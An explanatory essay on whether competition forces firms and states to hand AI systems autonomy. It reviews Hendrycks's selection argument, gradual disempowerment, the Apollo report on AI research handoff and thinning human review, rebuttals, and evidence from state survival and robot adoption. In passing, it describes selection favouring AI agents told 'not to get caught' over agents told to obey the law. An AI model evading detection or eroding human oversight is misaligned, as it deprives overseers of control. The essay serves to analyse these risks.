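# Did late adopters of automation lose, and what does that imply for giving AI systems autonomy?

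## What is the claim that competition forces us to give AI autonomy?

The competitive-pressure claim, an argument about the risks of AI, is that firms and states are forced to give AI systems autonomy because rivals outcompete those that refuse. Autonomy means the range of actions a system may take without a human approving each one. The question has become practical with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites. An agent can place an order with a supplier, for example, while a chatbot can only draft it. If the claim is true, caution by any single firm or government achieves little, because a bolder rival takes its place and AI systems end up with the same autonomy anyway.

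In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, imagines a chief executive with a new AI assistant. The assistant suggests purchases, which people then check. Months go by without an error, the checking takes time, and companies that restrict their AI less seem to be pulling ahead. The chief executive gives the assistant access to the bank account and lets it buy things by itself, then hands over wider tasks such as planning a marketing campaign, and ends up as little more than a figurehead.

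### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, sets out the reasoning behind the story. He starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes, so the same logic can apply outside biology.

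AI seems to meet all three conditions. Different companies and armed forces will want agents with different goals and limits on their behaviour. Developers build new systems by copying or modifying old ones, and even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Users keep the more accurate or efficient agents and drop the rest.

In Hendrycks's hypothetical story, people at first check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years in which they find nothing to correct, the company stops checking to save money. It then gives the system vaguer tasks, and to carry them out the system may get control of bank accounts and other AI systems, and even the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". Hendrycks also expects selection to loosen the limits on AI agents, because an agent ordered never to break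 the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. He considers this story far more realistic than the optimistic one he presents alongside it.

A clean record is weaker evidence than the chief executive thinks. An agent that has made 1,000 purchases without a mistake may still have a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and its record doesn't show how bad a rare mistake would be. So firms may well drop their checks too early, as Hendrycks fears, but it doesn't follow that they would prosper by doing so.

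He also appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. Applied to firms, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of autonomy a firm gives its AI, w is the factor by which the firm grows over some period, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is positive when firms that grant more autonomy also grow faster. It measures selection, the process by which better performers grow and worse ones shrink or disappear. The other term measures changes inside firms, including emulation, which means copying a rival's successful practice before selection removes the copier. Autonomy can spread by either route, but a cautious firm goes out of business under selection, while under emulation it changes its policy late and survives.

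Hendrycks popularised the argument by comparing AI to the industrial loom. A clothing company that still used hand looms today could not compete with companies using industrial ones, and he expects businesses that keep using human labour where AI can do the work to fail in the same way.

### Adopting a machine and letting it decide

The loom comparison treats two decisions as one: whether to adopt a technology and how much autonomy to give it. Adoption means starting to use a technology, however much control humans keep over its actions. The company with hand looms has refused to adopt. The chief executive in the story adopted AI on the first day, and the remaining question was whether someone would keep approving the purchases. A firm can adopt early and keep humans deciding, or adopt late and check nothing. A laggard, meaning a firm or state that adopts later than its rivals or grants less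 autonomy than they do, can therefore be behind in one respect and ahead in the other. The success of industrial looms over hand looms is not evidence that a mill with unattended looms beats a mill where someone can stop them.

AI companies themselves show that a company can adopt AI widely without giving it full autonomy. In the newest version of the competitive-pressure claim, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) predict that competition and technical progress will push the leading companies to hand over all of their AI research, "until no human remains in the loop". Their report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, comes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Adoption is nearly complete already. At Anthropic, its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the codebase, and the share of research and development work that AI leads rose from under 1% in February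 2026 to 26% in August. Human review has become thin, with people reading about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that automatic monitors flag each week. But people still set the general direction, and senior staff still make the decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model.

At this company, autonomy has followed adoption quickly but unevenly. If competition forces firms to give AI autonomy, we would expect this pattern, with the most serious decisions handed over last. We would also expect it if firms hand over only what is safe and then stop. The figures up to November 2026 fit both explanations.

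Economists have given a reason why a firm may do best to leave formal decisions with people, even where an AI system predicts better. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) draws on a 2020 result by Athey and colleagues about workers who can find out things that the AI does not know. Suppose a buyer in the purchasing department could learn, with some effort, that a supplier is close to bankruptcy. The effort is worthwhile if the buyer makes the decision. If the AI usually decides, the buyer stops making the effort, and the firm loses the information. This is theory, and it applies only as long as people can find out something useful that the AI cannot. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats the extent to which agents replace human decisions as "a design choice" that institutions can shape. People who think competition forces firms to give AI autonomy would reply that firms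 have no real choice if every firm that keeps human control loses its market.

### The same argument about states and societies

The general argument predates today's AI agents. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed it as an academic in work on technological determinism (the family of views on which technology shapes society more than people's choices do). He published the theory in 2015 and restated it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Critics of determinism had said that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group may ignore a new technology for a while, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. This competition limits which technologies a society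 can go on refusing.

His main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In his account, the government brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. This lasted for about two centuries. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and demanded trade. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new regime set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could. Japan's choice held only until a stronger power decided to end it. But Japan survived falling behind, and a few decades later it could fight Britain and the United States for control of Asia.

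The pressure is usually harder to see, because people act on it in advance. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash, and a government can likewise imagine losing a war and rearm before anyone attacks. This makes the theory hard to test, because a firm that removes human approval for fear of defeat looks just like one that does so because everyone else is doing it. Dafoe grants that the ideology of capitalism or of military greatness could explain such choices equally well. He also says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although appeals to national security still move governments.

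In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) applies the idea to AI. Most people accept that an intense race can tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Dafoe generalises this to any human value that reduces competitive performance, and calls the result value erosion. His possible examples from today's global economy include privacy and relative equality. Human control over decisions could erode in the same way if it slows a firm or an army down.

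A 2025 version of the claim, known as gradual disempowerment, extends it to a whole society. It argues that firms with strict human oversight lose ground to firms without it. The winners' wealth gives them influence over politics and culture, and laws and attitudes then shift towards still more delegation. People gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, and may be unable to win it back. None of this requires an AI system to seize power. Much of the argument depends on the firm-level step, because if firms with human oversight can compete, competition no longer drives the economic part of the process.

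### The opposing position

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transform economies over decades while people stay in charge of them.

They first disagree with Hendrycks about what is profitable. In their view, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." An organisation gives a system consequential work only after the system has done less important work reliably, so one that misreads its instructions should fail early, when little is at stake. They accept that firms will always be tempted to let AI do whole tasks, but they expect the resulting accidents to keep that temptation in check.

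Narayanan and Kapoor agree that races to the bottom on safety, in which firms gain by being careless, are common in industrial history, including in steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. These races happened because companies did not bear the costs of their own poor safety, and because customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. They ended once regulation put the costs back on the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor see self-driving cars as a recent example of safety and commercial success going together. Social media went worse, in their account, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They expect some future uses of AI to be like transport in this respect and others to be like social media.

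They see little reason for countries to race each other into careless use, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not set off an arms race. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large gap in their reply to the competitive-pressure claim, because so much of Dafoe's theory rests on war.

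Both camps expect competition to give AI systems more autonomy, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that people will lose control as a result. People often use "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which a person must approve or can stop a system's individual actions. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase only for a person approving every action. They expect that to fail in most settings, because either the approver starts approving actions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. But firms can also audit systems, monitor them and intervene when something looks wrong, restrict each system's access to what its task requires, and design actions so that people can undo them. Someone who fears the loss of control has to explain why competition would remove these less demanding checks too. Pistillo and colleagues' figures on how few transcripts people read suggest that it might. However,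 automatic monitors scan the rest, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI that supervises other AI among their methods of control.

### Four links in the claim

For competition to force a firm or a state to give AI autonomy, four things must be true together:

1. Autonomy improves performance.
2. The gap in performance is large enough to decide who survives.
3. Laggards cannot catch up in time.
4. No regulator, customer, insurer or court changes the payoffs.

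If one of these conditions fails in some industry, a firm there can keep people in charge and stay in business. Some people think AI differs too much from earlier machines for us to learn anything from the past, but even if they are right, the claim still requires these conditions to be true of AI.

To judge whether autonomy improves performance, we should compare an agent that acts alone with the same agent when a person approves its actions, rather than with a firm that has no AI. Suppose each check costs c and has probability p of catching a bad action, which would cost the firm L. Leaving delay aside, the firm gains by dropping the check only if c is greater than p × L. If a check costs $5 and one check in 1,000 catches a bad purchase, the firm gains by dropping checks when a bad purchase costs $2,000, because the expected loss is $2 per purchase. It loses when a bad purchase costs $20,000,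 because the expected loss is then $20. This would explain why firms might let an agent order stationery without approval long before they let it sign a merger.

The best argument for a large gap is that human steps cause delay. If a project has ten one-day stages and an AI system can finish any stage in almost no time, automating the first stage cuts the project from ten days to nine. Automating the ninth cuts it from two days to one, which doubles the speed. The last human steps therefore slow the project the most, relative to what it could achieve without them. This is a consequence of Amdahl's law, and Pistillo and colleagues build their forecast on it. They cite a statement from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A session that didn't have to wait could run five times as fast. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one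 time in August 2026, so an agent that waits delays its own task without holding up the company.

Even if companies that give AI autonomy grow faster, they may take a very long time to displace those that refuse. Suppose half of an industry grants autonomy and grows 3% a year, while the other half refuses and grows 2%. If no company copies another, the first group needs about 225 years to reach nine-tenths of the industry. If it grows 12% a year instead, it needs less than 24. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they establish that selection happens, but not whether it happens within the lifetime of anyone now running a company.

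AI companies expect an early advantage to compound into a lasting lead once models help to build their successors, but this is a forecast from interested parties. One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that a company that falls behind can recover. Microsoft's browser Internet Explorer fell far behind Google's Chrome and was eventually discontinued, but Microsoft stayed in business and built its next browser, Edge, on the technology underlying Chrome. If laggards in AI can do the same, a firm can wait until others have found out which actions are safe to hand over and still catch up.

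The payoffs also depend on who bears the loss L. If an agent's mistakes fall on strangers, the firm can ignore them, and dropping the check looks profitable however much harm it does. Court-awarded damages, higher insurance premiums and lost customers shift that loss back to the firm. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could thwart selection, but he means "unprecedented" coordination on a global scale. The safety rules that Narayanan and Kapoor cite were much more modest, often covering one industry in one country. Such rules can bind a purchasing department, but an army at war has no insurer, and its enemy will not obey its regulator.

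## How strongly do markets and wars remove those who fall behind?

Hendrycks predicts that rivals will outcompete the companies and countries that hold back. An outcompeted company might close or leave its industry. It might also survive with a smaller market share, keep its share but earn less profit, or be bought by a rival. Similarly, an outcompeted state might be conquered, or it might survive but lose territory, rank or the power to refuse another state's demands. After Perry's steamships arrived in 1853, Japan lost the power to refuse trade but kept its independence.

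These losses don't always occur together. If a market triples in size while a firm's share of it falls from 20% to 10%, the firm sells 50% more than before. Steady profits, by contrast, can hide the pressure to automate. If every firm in an industry automates and passes the savings on to customers, they may all earn about what they earned before, but a firm that had refused to automate would have had to sell at the new, lower price with its old costs.

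Competition forces a firm to give AI systems autonomy only if refusing would cause a severe loss, such as bankruptcy. If refusing would only lower the return from 10% a year to 8%, an owner may accept that to keep people in charge of large decisions. The managers of a listed company have less freedom to do so, since their shareholders may disagree.

Similarly, the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall notes that Norway, Niger and North Korea all manage to survive, but that surviving as a great power is hard. He argues that competition for that rank often rewards risky and aggressive behaviour. Napoleon and Bismarck did not maximise their countries' chances of survival, but they made those countries the dominant powers in Europe for a time. A government that wants to lead may therefore feel much more pressure to take risks with a new technology than one that only wants to stay independent.

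### Why simple comparisons mislead

Even if early adopters of a technology did better than laggards, waiting may not have caused the difference. The comparison may suffer from selection bias, either because the groups already differed in ways that affect the result or because some firms are missing from the data.

Well-run firms often adopt first, which can distort comparisons. For example, 100 well-run firms might grow 4% a year and 100 badly run ones 1%, with or without a new machine. If 80 of the well-run firms and 20 of the others buy it, the adopters grow 3.4% a year on average. The non-adopters, meaning firms that did not adopt during the period studied, grow 1.6%. Comparing the two averages would credit the machine with 1.8 percentage points of growth that came from good management. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing how a firm's growth changes when it adopts with how growth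 changes at similar firms that don't. Studies of factory robots depend heavily on such methods.

Failed firms also drop out of the record. Suppose 100 firms adopt a technology early and 100 others wait, all of equal size. Of the early adopters, 30 go bankrupt and 70 grow by 20%. The firms that wait all survive and grow by 5%. A later survey of the surviving firms would show the early adopters ahead by 15 percentage points. But with the bankrupt firms included, the early adopters shrank by 16% as a group and did far worse than the firms that waited. The same bias can make waiting look safer than it was, if the missing firms are ones that waited and closed before anyone collected the data.

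### How long displacement takes

Hendrycks's argument from natural selection gives the direction of change but not its speed. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument lacked a formal model. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and asked why anyone should leap to extreme conclusions without one.

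Cowen wanted the model to include people's taste in assistants and the contract between a principal, who wants some work done, and the agent who does it. At least early on, people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, and he doubts that most of us want ruthless ones. As for contracts, if an AI system is risk-neutral, meaning that only its average reward affects its choices, people might get the best possible result from it by making its reward depend on what it achieves. If it is risk-averse, it will do less than the ideal amount of work, but often still a fair amount. If AI systems did no useful work, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection. Cowen expects these forces to operate at least for a while, but is less sure of their long-term effects. The point about contracts assumes that AI systems respond to incentives much as people do.

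His additions concern which kinds of AI system competition rewards. A firm that is deciding whether to keep its checks also needs to know how fast its rivals could displace it, and a much simpler model helps with that. Let s be the laggards' share of a market, and suppose their sales grow more slowly than everyone else's by g a year. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's is s/(1 − s), also called the odds. Over t years it shrinks by the factor e^(−gt):

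s(t)/(1 − s(t)) = e^(−gt) × s(0)/(1 − s(0))

The odds are 1 when the laggards hold half the market and 1/9 when they hold a tenth. Their share therefore takes (ln 9)/g, or about 2.2/g, years to fall from half to a tenth.

| Growth gap g | From half the market to a tenth | From a tenth to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 220 years | 240 years |
| 3% a year | 73 years | 80 years |
| 10% a year | 22 years | 24 years |
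| 30% a year | 7.3 years | 8 years |

At a gap of 3%, the decline would take longer than the career of any chief executive who chose to keep human approval. At 30%, that executive might have to live through all of it. The laggards may also keep growing while they lose ground. If their sales grow 2% a year while everyone else's grow 5%, they will sell more than four times as much after 73 years as they did at the start.

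In this model the laggards' share never reaches zero. But real firms have costs that don't shrink with sales, such as product development, and they close when they can no longer cover them. So a firm may close long before its share becomes negligible.

The gap can also change over time. If AI compounds its own advantages, as the leading AI companies expect, g will grow. If g starts at 3% a year and doubles every five years, the fall from half to a tenth takes about 17 years instead of 73. But g can also shrink to zero if the laggards copy the leaders. Displacement is also faster in markets prone to tipping, where each user gains from being where the others are, so the whole market can move rapidly to one supplier. Trading in futures on German government bonds (Bunds) moved to an electronic exchange in this way in the late 1990s.

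### How reliably markets punish weaker firms

Armen Alchian proposed an evolutionary theory of the firm in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that managers who don't know the future cannot maximise profit, but that the market still keeps the firms that happen to make profits and removes those that make losses. Some survivors are just lucky, and a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, which may not be hard. Alchian also gave imitation a large role, because managers who can't work out the best policy can at least copy what successful firms seem to be doing.

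Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built formal models along these lines in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Firms in the models follow routines, which are settled ways of doing things such as setting prices or choosing equipment. A firm keeps its routines while profits are good enough. When profits fall too low, it looks for better ones by trying something new or copying another firm. Profitable firms invest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink.

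The growth gap g might come from reinvested savings. Suppose a firm needs one dollar of equipment for every dollar of yearly sales. If a new method saves it three cents per dollar of sales, and it invests all of that in more equipment, it can grow three percentage points faster. If it pays half of the saving to shareholders, the gain is only one and a half points. A large saving can therefore produce a small g. The falling profits that shrink a laggard may also prompt it to look for a better method of its own and catch up.

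Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry, which we would not expect if markets removed weak firms quickly. *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson's review of the research, reports that within a narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one.

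These differences also last. A plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its lead or lag from one year to the next. At 70%, half of a gap would close in about two years if no new gaps opened, but they constantly do, so the industry stays unequal while individual plants catch up or slip back. Some of the measured inequality probably isn't real, because productivity is measured as what remains after accounting for a plant's inputs, which includes data errors and differences in prices and worker quality. Even so, plants can survive for years well behind the best in their industry.

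Markets penalize inefficiency to some extent, since less productive plants are more likely to close. Syverson's work on ready-mixed concrete suggests that the penalty depends on how easily customers can switch suppliers. Trucks cannot carry wet concrete very far, so each plant competes mainly with its neighbours. He found fewer very inefficient plants where many were close together, since builders there can more easily switch to a better one.

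But the market rewards profit, and an efficient firm isn't always profitable. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson showed this in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They chose simple products, including white bread, concrete, block ice and cardboard boxes, for which the American census recorded physical quantities as well as revenue. This let them separate how much a plant produced from the prices it charged.

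Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves an hour and sells them at $3, while another makes 120 with the same workers and ovens but can charge only $2.40. The slower bakery takes in $300 an hour and the faster one $288, so the slower one may well outlast its rival. In the census data, physical efficiency helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more. A firm that keeps human approval might therefore survive with higher costs, but only if customers value the checks enough to pay extra and can tell which firms carry them out. Strong demand can equally protect a firm that is careless.

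### How often states die

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains much of states' behaviour by their need to survive with no authority above them. Waltz compared states to firms in a market, but noted that many firms die and few states do. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new American businesses close within five years, or roughly 13% a year. Fazal's *State Death*, a book on invasion and occupation over the last two centuries, reports that nearly half of the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Even if all of those deaths happened before the end of 1945, the average risk was only about 0.5% a year. Young firms are especially fragile, but the difference is still large.

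In the article *State Death in the International System*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004) tested how power, alliances, and a position between two rivals affect a state's survival. She used event history analysis, which estimates how a state's circumstances affect its risk of dying at any given time. The method includes states that still exist, so it avoids the mistake of studying only those that died.

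Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Fazal argues that each rival fears the other will conquer the buffer and gain strength from it, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. Poland, which its neighbours divided among themselves in the 18th century, is the classic example. The link between power and survival was tenuous, which counts against the view that war regularly eliminates the weak. But power is not the same as modern technology, and a small state can be advanced without being powerful.

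Fazal also found that violent state death, through conquest and occupation, almost stopped after 1945. She attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted, and warns that such deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed. So a state's penalty for falling behind depends partly on what other states will tolerate. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, an international coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months.

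Lists of recognised states can make selection between states look weaker than it was, because they can leave out many of the losers. For years before 1920, the Correlates of War project, the standard source in this field, generally counts a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Many African and Asian societies that industrial powers conquered in the 19th century did not qualify. The Mahdist state in Sudan was one of the societies conquered. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Mahdist soldiers and lost about 50 of its own, and the Mahdist state soon ceased to exist.

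In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) also counts what he calls territorial contenders, which control a populated territory without formal diplomatic recognition, as Somaliland does today. This gives him many more state deaths to study, but he still finds no relationship between a state's strength and its death. He also finds that states that win conflicts do not survive longer.

In his review of the book, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a political scientist at the University of Essex and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, stresses instead that defeat raises a state's risk of death. Both findings can be true, since losing a war may shorten a state's life even if winning one does not lengthen it. Gleditsch considers the results more consistent with a society of states that follow shared rules than with realism, the school to which Waltz belongs. He also points out that Lemke counts it as a death when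 a territorial contender replaces a government. Some of these deaths are therefore closer to regime change than to conquest.

The smallest states show how little survival can depend on military strength. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868, and San Marino could not have stopped an Italian invasion at any time in the last two centuries. Both survived the unification of Germany and Italy, which absorbed much larger kingdoms such as Hanover and the Two Sicilies. They survived because their neighbours tolerated them, not because they kept up with anyone's weapons. A large state with powerful enemies can't rely on the same tolerance.

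### How a technology spreads while almost everyone survives

States adopt new technology under pressure from their rivals even though few of them cease to exist. Milner and Solstad study this pressure over almost two centuries in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They note that nearly all countries use technology invented elsewhere. For most countries, foreign sources account for around 90% or more of the productivity growth that comes from technology, so most states are laggards in this sense most of the time.

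Adoption is also not automatic, because established industries lobby against technologies that threaten them and governments often give in. Milner and Solstad argue that governments are less willing to give in when they face foreign threats. In their mathematical model, firms that oppose a new technology and consumers who want it each offer the government support, and the government decides how far to help or block the technology. With some probability, the country then has a dispute with another country. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down, and if they are close in strength, both escalate. A country that backs down or loses is left worse off.

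A modest improvement in technology changes the result of a conflict more often when power is spread more evenly among states, because when a few states hold most of the power, a typical opponent is either far stronger or far weaker. When power is more even, governments therefore have more reason to support new technology, and the industries that oppose it have less reason to fight. The fear of having to back down is enough to have this effect, even if no state is destroyed. Milner and Solstad quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or go under.

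To test the theory, they measured how fast countries took up 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They combined this with a standard index of how concentrated power was in each year:

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's share of the world's power, estimated from population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. A fall of one standard deviation, from the average of 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with technology use growing by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. That increase of about 31% in the growth rate was larger than the effects of civil war, war between states or a change of political regime.

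The result is weaker than you would expect from the main analysis's 82,567 observations, because all countries share the same concentration figure in a given year, so there are at most 188 separate values of the supposed cause. Milner and Solstad therefore also ran the analysis on yearly world averages and found the same relationship. They report that changes in concentration help to predict later changes in adoption, which makes it less likely that adoption is driving concentration. But a third factor could still drive both. After 1945, for instance, the recovery of war-damaged countries could have both spread power more evenly and sped up adoption. Their case study of Sweden's first railways is useful here because it traces how worries about international competition led policymakers to change course.

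Tractors and telephones are examples of adopting technology, not of letting it make decisions. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that competition between states also shapes how states organise themselves internally. If they are right, competition could affect which decisions a government leaves to officials and which it hands to machines, as well as which machines it buys.

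The rise of the modern state is a historical example. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argues that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over rival institutions, such as leagues of trading cities, partly because of reforms like standardising weights and measures, which made their economies more efficient and increased their capacity to wage war. He also attributes their success to rulers copying the territorial state and to states preferring to deal with others like themselves. A form of government can therefore disappear even when most of the people and towns that lived under it carry on under another.

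Competition can push states towards different structures. *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* links it to larger, more decentralised empires in sparse systems of states, and to larger, more centralised states in dense ones. Competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. By analogy, rivalry might push one army to give its machines more autonomy and another to tighten its chain of command, depending on what each already finds useful.

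Armies often copy their rivals after a single defeat. In 1866 Prussian infantry with breech-loading rifles beat an Austrian army that still used muzzle-loaders. Austria lost its influence in Germany but survived, and it adopted breech-loaders the next year. Other things also contributed to the Prussian victory, including better staff work, which would take Austria much longer to copy than a rifle.

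Emulation of this kind can be much faster than selection. Take again a market in which the laggards start with half the sales and grow three percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else. Now suppose that laggards also switch to the leaders' method at a rate m of 10% a year. Their share then changes at the rate

ds/dt = −g·s(1 − s) − m·s

The term with g is selection and the term with m is emulation, the same division as in the Price equation. At the start, selection reduces the laggards' share by 0.75 percentage points a year and emulation reduces it by 5. The fall from half the market to a tenth now takes about 13 years instead of 73. If g is zero, so that laggards lose nothing by waiting, the fall still takes only about 16 years. How fast a technology spreads is therefore very weak evidence of how severely competition harms those who wait.

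Firms can also copy a practice that doesn't work. Suppose 100 firms let their AI agents buy supplies without approval, and each has a 10% chance per year of a mistake that bankrupts it. After five years, about 59 will still be in business, and they will have saved the cost of checking all that time. Their competitors will see only these survivors. If they copy them, autonomy will spread through the industry even if the savings never justified the risk.

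## Did manufacturers that adopted robots late lose?

The best statistical evidence that late adopters lose comes from factory robots. In studies of thousands of manufacturers in Spain, France and the Netherlands, firms without robots seem to have lost work to rivals that had them in all three countries. The losses were mostly moderate, though, and it is hard to tell how much of them the robots caused.

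### Spain

*Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) uses a survey of about 5,500 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. Every four years, the firms reported whether they used robots, meaning programmable machines that can weld, paint, lift or assemble. Firms that had adopted robots by 1998 expanded their workforce by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while firms that never adopted them cut theirs by more than 20%.

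This comparison covers only firms that stayed in the survey throughout, about 25 adopters and 63 non-adopters. It also has selection bias, because the adopters were already larger and more productive. Firms in the top quarter by output were 15 percentage points more likely to later adopt robots than firms in the bottom quarter, even after accounting for differences in skills, equipment and exports.

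To reduce this bias, Koch and his co-authors compared changes in output at adopters and non-adopters in the same industry, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters' output grows by 30% and non-adopters' by 10%, the estimated effect of the robots is 20 percentage points. Because the method compares only changes, a firm that is always bigger or better run than others doesn't distort the result.

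They also reweighted the firms to make adopters and non-adopters more alike. They used each firm's sales, growth, productivity, exports and other characteristics to estimate the probability p that it would adopt robots. They then weighted each adopter by 1/p and each non-adopter by 1/(1 − p). An adopter with a 20% chance of adopting counts five times, because it resembles the firms that didn't adopt and makes a good comparison for them. An adopter with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times.

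With these corrections, robots raised a firm's output by 20–25% within four years and its jobs by about 10%. Labour costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of output. Four years before adopting robots, firms had an estimated 5% to 7% more output than expected, which is not statistically different from zero. But the estimate is imprecise, so some of the growth may have come before the robots.

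The estimates for non-adopters come from comparing industries where robots spread quickly with industries where they spread slowly. If robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, the remaining firms would lose about 10% of their jobs and 15% to 18% of their output. A rise that large is realistic, since by 2014 firms with robots employed almost half of the workers in the survey.

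However, robot users' share of sales can mislead as a measure of how far robots have spread. Suppose that robot users and other firms each sell €50 million of goods, and the other firms then lose €10 million of sales to cheap imports. The robot users' share rises from 50% to 56% although nobody has bought a robot. The spread of robots would then appear to have shrunk non-adopters, when the cause was imports. Koch and his co-authors report similar results when they count the firms that use robots instead of measuring those firms' sales, which answers part of this objection. But when they use the number of robots installed in each industry, the estimated effect on non-adopters' jobs is close to zero. The effect on their output is still negative but no longer statistically significant with the full set of controls.

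### France and the Netherlands

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) covers 55,390 French manufacturers that were active from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots in those years, but they accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Over the five years, their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew by about 20% more than that of similar firms, and their hours of work grew by 11% more. Giving larger firms more weight reduces these differences to 9% and 5%.

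The researchers then measured each firm's exposure to competition from robot buyers. For example, a firm might make 60% of its sales in an industry where robot buyers have 30% of the market, and the other 40% in one where they have 5%. Its exposure would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%. The researchers could then compare firms that had the same main business but whose other products faced different amounts of competition from robot buyers.

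When rivals' adoption was 10 percentage points higher by this measure, a firm's hours of work fell by 2.5% and its value added by 2.1%. The fall in hours is statistically significant, but the estimate for value added is too imprecise to rule out no loss. Both estimates give more weight to large firms, and the losses are about 1% each if all firms count equally. The online appendix to *Competing with Robots* reports results for other measures of rivals' adoption, and most of them also give job losses of around 1%. Average exposure to rivals' adoption was about 20 points, so a typical worker's firm would have lost between 2% and 5% of its hours over five years if it had no robots itself.

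Firms without robots lost more jobs than the adopters gained. Across an industry, a 20-percentage-point increase in adoption was associated with a 3.2% drop in employment. The adopters' job gains are therefore a poor guide to how robots affect workers overall, but they are consistent with adopters taking business from their rivals.

The Dutch results are in the same direction. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) combined trade records with tax and production data for 2009 to 2020, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. Adopters' output rose by 14.9% and their hours of work by 4.3%, compared with similar firms. A one standard deviation increase in rivals' adoption reduced a non-adopter's value added by 4.4% and its hours by 6%. An increase of that size is large by Dutch standards. Among workers at non-adopting firms,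 it was about 11 percentage points, while rivals' adoption averaged only 3%.

Dutch firms might buy robots because of something else happening in their industry, such as a new product that wins customers from older ones. The researchers therefore used only the part of Dutch adoption that they could predict from robot use in the same industry in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier. Events in the Dutch market can't have caused that foreign robot use. This instrumental-variable approach works only if Korean and Taiwanese robots affected Dutch firms in no other way. The researchers say that the two countries don't compete directly with Dutch firms. If Korean factories did take customers from Dutch ones, the estimated effect of Dutch robots would include some of that damage.

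The Dutch data also suggest that rivals' robots can raise a firm's labor costs. Firms with robots hire more people for work that robots can't do, which pushes up pay for these workers at other firms. A one standard deviation increase in rivals' adoption raised their hourly wages at non-adopting firms by about 3%. A firm without robots may therefore have to pay more for workers such as engineers while losing customers.

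### Did the robots cause the difference?

A firm that wins a large order may expand and buy a robot to cope with the extra work. A before-and-after comparison would then make the robot look like the cause of growth that came from the order. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found signs of this among 57,110 French manufacturers, including 859 robot importers, between 1994 and 2013.

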